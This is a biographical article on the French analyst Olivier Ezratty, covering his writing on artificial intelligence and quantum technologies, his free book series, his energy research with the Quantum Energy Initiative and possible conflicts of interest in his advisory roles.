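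He also argued in the 2017 book that artificial intelligence was not a product like a word processor, because a company had to build each system from dozens of software components, largely by trial and error. He placed the whole field in its "stone age". ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, gave ordinary users a ready-made product. More than a billion people now use artificial intelligence, many through assistants of this kind. Companies that want to connect a model to their own data and procedures still have to do some of the assembly he described.

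In *Douze mythes*, Ezratty rightly denied that Watson for Oncology, a program IBM was promoting as a source of advice on cancer treatment, was replacing cancer specialists. He cited the journalist Casey Ross, who had found that the program fell far short of IBM's promises. He also argued that Watson could not give sound advice because it relied on published research, and cited a review in which scientists had failed to reproduce 90% of the results of 53 major cancer studies. He thought artificial intelligence already worked well for medical images, where it did not have to deal with the same biological complexity. IBM sold much of its Watson Health business in 2022.

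In the same article, he criticized the essayist Laurent Alexandre for telling a meeting of French employers that the productivity of artificial intelligence grew a hundredfold every year. Ezratty asked what unit Alexandre was using, and pointed out that raw speed in deep-learning calculations had risen by a factor of 1.8 to 9.3 between two generations of Nvidia's chips. His objection was sound, but even this much slower progress made his own views on deep learning outdated within a decade.

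The last edition, *Les usages de l'intelligence artificielle 2021* (Ezratty, 2021), came out in February 2021 and added material on artificial intelligence's energy consumption and its uses during the Covid-19 pandemic. Ezratty ended the series before ChatGPT appeared, so no edition covers it. By then he was applying the same method to *Understanding Quantum Technologies*, which he first published in September 2021.

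## The move to quantum technologies, 2018 to 2026

A quantum computer works with qubits. Like the bits in an ordinary computer, a qubit can be 0 or 1, but it can also be in a superposition, a weighted combination of the two. Fully describing *n* qubits can take 2ⁿ numbers, so each extra qubit doubles the count. But reading a qubit still gives only a 0 or a 1, so a quantum computer helps only with problems for which someone has found a way to make the right answer likely to appear.

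Errors are the main obstacle. Engineers make qubits from superconducting circuits, atoms, electrons or particles of light, and slight disturbances destroy the information in them. Error rates are many orders of magnitude higher than in ordinary processors, according to Physics Today's *How much electricity does a quantum computer need?* (2026). The remedy is to spread the information of one "logical" qubit over many physical ones and keep checking them for faults. A fault-tolerant quantum computer (FTQC) would calculate with logical qubits. It must also keep errors from spreading as it calculates and reads out the result, according to Ezratty's *the scientific and technology challenges of FTQC* (2026).

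This protection requires many physical qubits. In a table in *the energetics challenges of FTQC*, Ezratty (2025) estimates that a logical qubit with an error rate of one in a million takes about 1,500 physical qubits, and one with a rate of one in ten trillion about 9,600. Google's Willow chip has 105 physical qubits and holds a single logical qubit. The totals depend heavily on hardware quality. In his formula, the logical error rate falls by a fixed factor each time the group of physical qubits grows by one step, and his table implies a factor of a little over two. If better qubits raised that factor to ten, about 160 would be enough for the one-in-a-million case.

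### From a talk in Nantes to full-time work

Ezratty came to quantum technologies as a popularizer. In June 2018 he and Fanny Bouton gave a talk for the general public, *Le quantique c'est fantastique*, at the Web2day festival in Nantes. That September he published *Comprendre l'informatique quantique* ("Understanding Quantum Computing"), a free e-book in French that he updated in 2019 and 2020. In 2018, the year he took up the field, he also worked on the quantum computing sector with Bpifrance, a public body.

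He and Bouton started a news podcast, *Quantum*, in September 2019. It reached its 83rd episode with the news of August 2026. In March 2020 they added *Decode Quantum*, a series of one-hour interviews that they produced with Frenchweb. *Podcasts quantiques* (Ezratty, 2024) lists 73 episodes, including two still to come. The guests included the physicists Alain Aspect and Michel Devoret, who both later won Nobel Prizes, and Jay Gambetta of IBM. Xavier Waintal, a physicist at the French atomic energy commission (CEA), explained why he doubted that anyone could build large quantum computers. Many other guests had founded or worked for French startups, including Quandela, Pasqal, Alice & Bob and C12. The hosts earn nothing from the podcasts. They put *Decode Quantum* on hold in 2026.

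Since 2021, Ezratty has worked only on quantum technologies. That September he took charge of the quantum computing minor for final-year students at EPITA, and since 2023 he has taught in the school's quantum major. He also runs a seminar for the CEA's training institute and for companies. Since December 2024 he has taught the history of classical computing, semiconductors and artificial intelligence at the École normale supérieure Paris-Saclay.

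### *Understanding Quantum Technologies*

He switched to English with the 2021 edition and widened the title from quantum computing to quantum technologies. The book has more than doubled in length since then.

| Edition | Pages | Change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | 836 | – |
| September 2022 | 1,128 | +292 |
| September 2023 | 1,366 | +238 |
| September 2024 | 1,554 | +188 |
| September 2025 | 1,524 | −30 |
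| September 2026 | 1,822 | +298 |

In his English biography, Ezratty dates the 1,822-page edition "September 2016", an obvious misprint for 2026. The page's opening lines still present the 2025 edition as current.

Ezratty (2025) explains in *Understanding Quantum Technologies 2025* that he moved the book from Microsoft Word to LaTeX, a typesetting system common in scientific publishing, and fitted more content into slightly fewer pages. The update took him five months. He thanks the AI assistants Gemini, ChatGPT and Copilot for help with the conversion and the content, but does not say which parts of the content they worked on.

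That edition has five parts. The first covers the history of quantum physics, its basic ideas and the engineering of a quantum computer. The longest, at 452 pages, describes each type of qubit and the companies building it, along with supporting equipment such as refrigerators. The other three cover software and case studies, communications and sensing, and the countries, investors and companies in the field. He ends with a chapter on fake quantum science, a successor to the "quantum washing" section of his last CES report. The book mentions more than 870 suppliers and cites over 9,450 sources.

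Ezratty writes the book mainly for computer scientists, IT specialists and software developers, and some chapters require university-level science. He also recommends it to physicists, most of whom specialize in a narrow part of the field. In *Actualités quantiques de septembre 2025*, Ezratty (2025) says the book's readers now range from newcomers in non-scientific jobs to doctoral students and researchers. He says many quantum startups ask new recruits to learn from it, but names none. In February 2025, the news magazine The Wire China reproduced his chart of Chinese quantum investment, which is some outside evidence of the book's use.

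Like his earlier books, it is free and brings him paid talks and courses, which he describes as a short version of what he gives away.

### Hype and timelines

In *Mitigating the quantum hype*, Ezratty (2022) accused suppliers and some research organizations of exaggeration, and investors of a "funding frenzy" for immature startups. He said governments had added to both with their national programs. But he rejected the claim that quantum computing was a scam, and thought its science and companies were fairly sound compared with those of earlier technology fashions. He also thought hype could be useful if it attracted money and talent and if progress followed. He warned of a "quantum winter", in which funders would withdraw after years of broken promises, as they had from artificial intelligence in the early 1970s and again around 1990.

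He drew on products he knew from CES, such as home 3D printers. He argued that they had failed because few households needed enough plastic parts to justify a $300 machine and hours of printing. He thought people who predicted consumer adoption of quantum computing should learn from that failure. He also criticized the research firm Gartner's "hype cycle", a curve on which expectations rise to a peak, collapse and then recover as the technology matures. The curve combines public excitement with technical maturity, which are different quantities, and leaves out technologies that never recover.

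Ezratty outlined scenarios in his own forecast. Quantum computing could remain highly uncertain for the next two decades, unless researchers achieved significant breakthroughs within five years, by early 2027. Google's 2024 Willow experiment is a good candidate for one, because the errors of its logical qubit fell as the engineers used more physical qubits. But Physics Today reported that, as of June 2026, quantum computers still did not reliably solve useful problems. Ezratty had not specified which breakthroughs would count, so the evidence could still support either scenario.

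The next year he gave a more technical reason for caution. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades. In *Is there a Moore's law for quantum computing?*, Ezratty (2023) answered "yes and no". Builders struggle to make large numbers of good qubits, and the measures of progress depend too much on one another and on the type of qubit for a single curve to describe them. By 2025 he was also warning that a calculation that is practical on one fault-tolerant machine could take prohibitively long on another, because superconducting and silicon qubits perform an operation in nanoseconds and trapped ions in microseconds.

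In August 2026, IBM announced that it had reached quantum advantage, the point at which a quantum computer does something ordinary computers cannot. It relied on three papers written with partners. In *Actualités quantiques d’août 2026*, Ezratty (2026) called the claim debatable. With the University of Chicago, IBM had run a hard-to-simulate circuit of up to 70 qubits and 2,415 two-qubit operations. He regarded this as a software building block rather than a practical use, and objected that IBM was calling its qubits "logical" when it had only discarded faulty results. With the Israeli company Qedma, IBM had simulated a magnetic system on 74 qubits after exhausting the capacity of a Japanese supercomputer. He accepted that classical machines could not match this for now, but saw no obvious industrial application.

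He and IBM therefore disagree more about the meaning of "advantage" than about the experiments. IBM can use the term for a calculation that outperforms classical computers, even if the result has no practical use. Ezratty reserves it for useful calculations, which matter more to the companies and investors he advises.

Other analysts are more optimistic. S&P Global (2026) considered that current machines were already producing real-world results and expected fault-tolerant ones within three to four years. Its main example was a model of a 12,635-atom protein complex, produced in May 2026 by IBM, the Cleveland Clinic and the Japanese institute RIKEN. This is closer to a practical use than the magnetic simulation. But the team combined two quantum computers with two supercomputers, so the size of the molecule alone does not show that the quantum part was necessary. S&P Global's forecast is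 close to IBM's own schedule of a machine called Starling in 2029 and a larger one, Bluejay, in 2032.

Ezratty is most persuasive when he can check a claim against basic physics. In the same post, he challenged SaxonQ, a German startup that had announced room-temperature computers with 128 and 512 qubits. He explained that the qubits came in separate groups of eight, and that sixteen such groups are not equivalent to 128 connected qubits. The arithmetic supports him, since describing sixteen independent groups takes 16 × 2⁸, or 4,096 numbers, which any laptop can handle, while describing 128 connected qubits can take 2¹²⁸, a 39-digit number.

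Despite his doubts, he does not oppose public or private funding. In February 2026, *Techniques de l'Ingénieur* published an interview with him under a headline describing Europe as having solid quantum companies but too little money.

### The Quantum Energy Initiative

Ezratty's longest collaboration with physicists concerns energy. The physicist Alexia Auffèves, then at the French national research center CNRS in Grenoble, issued the founding call in *Quantum technologies need a Quantum Energy Initiative* (2021). She argued that researchers did not agree on whether quantum computers would save energy or on how to find out. Auffèves, Robert Whitney, Janine Splettstoesser and Ezratty founded the Quantum Energy Initiative network in 2022, as De Castro (2025) recounts in *Rethinking Energy in the Quantum Age*. More than 700 people have since signed up, and Ezratty sits on its scientific board.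 Auffèves told De Castro that the network's purpose was to prevent greenwashing by giving people objective figures to check companies' claims.

It mainly studies the performance of a calculation relative to the energy consumed. A working group at IEEE, an international engineering association, is drafting a standard on this basis for all types of qubit, which has to count the energy used by the control equipment. Superconducting qubits work best at a few hundredths of a degree above absolute zero, and in one recent estimate, cooling took about 80% of a small machine's power. Improving one component in isolation can increase total energy use. In an idealized model, researchers found cases where a computer used less energy at a higher temperature, even though it then needed more qubits for error correction.

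Physics Today reported in June 2026 on Ezratty's rough comparison of six quantum computers that leading companies are developing. He estimated how much power each would draw with 4,000 logical qubits. The estimates ranged from under 1 megawatt to over 100 megawatts. Most fell within the range of today's top supercomputers, the largest of which draw around 40 megawatts. He offered the figures as a demonstration because most suppliers do not publish their power consumption, so the spread is more informative than any single value.

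Energy is power multiplied by time, so a computer's running time also matters. Edward Parker of the research organization RAND estimated in 2023 that breaking a common form of encryption, 2048-bit RSA, on a superconducting machine would take 890 megawatt-hours, roughly the annual electricity use of 85 American households. A 100-megawatt computer would use that much energy in nine hours. A 1-megawatt computer would take 37 days to use it, so it would save energy only if it finished the task sooner.

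*The energetic challenges of fault-tolerant quantum computing* (Fellous-Asiani, Emeriau and colleagues, 2026), with Ezratty as last author, proposes a test of "energy acceptability". If a quantum computer solves a problem that no classical machine can, there is no classical energy use to compare it with, so the test is whether the result is worth what it costs the user. This is sensible economics, but the test is much easier to pass than one that requires using less energy than a rival. Ezratty also points out that total energy use may stay small if quantum computers remain specialized research tools, as most supercomputers have.

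### Research papers

Ezratty does his research as an associate of EPITA's laboratory. In 2023 he published a review in the *European Physical Journal A* in which he assesses other people's results on superconducting qubits. It is similar to the hardware chapters of his book.

His work with Philippe Grangier, a quantum optics specialist at the Institut d'Optique near Paris, is further from anything he had done before. It concerns quantum foundations, the study of what quantum theory implies about reality. Ezratty dates their paper in the journal *Entropy* to 2025. It is probably *The Two-Spin Enigma*, which he features on his site and wrote with Grangier, Auffèves, Nayla Farouki and Mathias Van den Bossche. He does not say which part of the argument was his. The subject is linked to the energy research because Auffèves believes a better theory of measurement is needed to find the minimum energy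 a quantum computation requires.

Ezratty coordinated the writing of the 2025 European paper on artificial intelligence and quantum computing. That year he also contributed to the chapters on uses, types of qubit and links with supercomputers in the French Academy of Technologies' report on fault-tolerant computing. Editing and synthesis of this kind suit a generalist, and they are easier to credit to him than the *Entropy* paper, where his share is unknown.

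### Expert roles and conflicts of interest

Ezratty assesses quantum projects for several public bodies. He works on the i-Nov, i-Lab, i-Démo and deep-tech funding programs for Bpifrance, and on national quantum strategy programs for the ANR, the French research funding agency. Since June 2024 he has belonged to the expert group that helps Inria, the national computer science institute, select high-risk research. In March 2026 he joined the European Quantum Computing Assessment Board and became an editor of the European Union's research and industry agenda for quantum technologies. *Actualités quantiques d’avril 2026* (Ezratty, 2026) covered the board's creation as one of the month's main international stories.

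Private investors have also consulted Ezratty. In his French biography of December 2024, he wrote that he carried out due diligence (checks before an investment) on startups for funds in France and elsewhere. He does not mention this work in the English biography he updated in October 2026, so he may have stopped. Ezratty (2026) relates in *Actualités de décembre 2025* that he talked and dined with many investors who knew his book at a conference that month, and that they discussed the challenges facing each type of qubit and supplier.

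These roles overlap with his work on the book. An expert who reads a funding application learns unpublished information about the company, which he must keep out of his writing. If he has recommended an investment, he has a reason to hope the company succeeds. Ezratty also depends on suppliers for information and corrections. Raphaël Lescanne of Alice & Bob helped with the 2025 edition's pages on cat qubits, the type his company makes. People from C12 and Welinq also helped, and Christophe Jurczak of Quantonation, a fund that invests in quantum startups, wrote the foreword. Ezratty names them all in his acknowledgements.

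Quandela illustrates the difficulty. Pierre-Emmanuel Emeriau, who works there, co-wrote the energy paper and an article that Ezratty published in the *Annales des Mines* in July 2026. The following month Ezratty used a comparison he had made with Gemini's help to argue that SaxonQ's photons compared unfavorably with Quandela's. He mentioned the joint article in the same post, so an attentive reader could make the connection, but he did not point it out where he made the comparison. His main objection to SaxonQ does not depend on Quandela.

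He does make a general disclosure at the end of that post, listing his work as a teacher, author, trainer and technical expert for public bodies, and his part in founding the Quantum Energy Initiative. He also states that Bouton leads quantum activities at the cloud company OVHcloud. He names no private clients there, and says nothing about investment funds or whether he owns shares in any of the companies he covers. In the French biography he insists that he is not a journalist, which is fair, but people still use his book to compare suppliers.

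Few people know the whole field well enough to assess it, and public bodies would lose a useful adviser if they excluded everyone who writes about it or works with its companies. Ezratty could reduce the problem by noting in each company's entry whether he has worked with or assessed that company. Confidentiality might prevent him from naming the investment cases, but he could still name the co-authors and proofreaders he already thanks in public.
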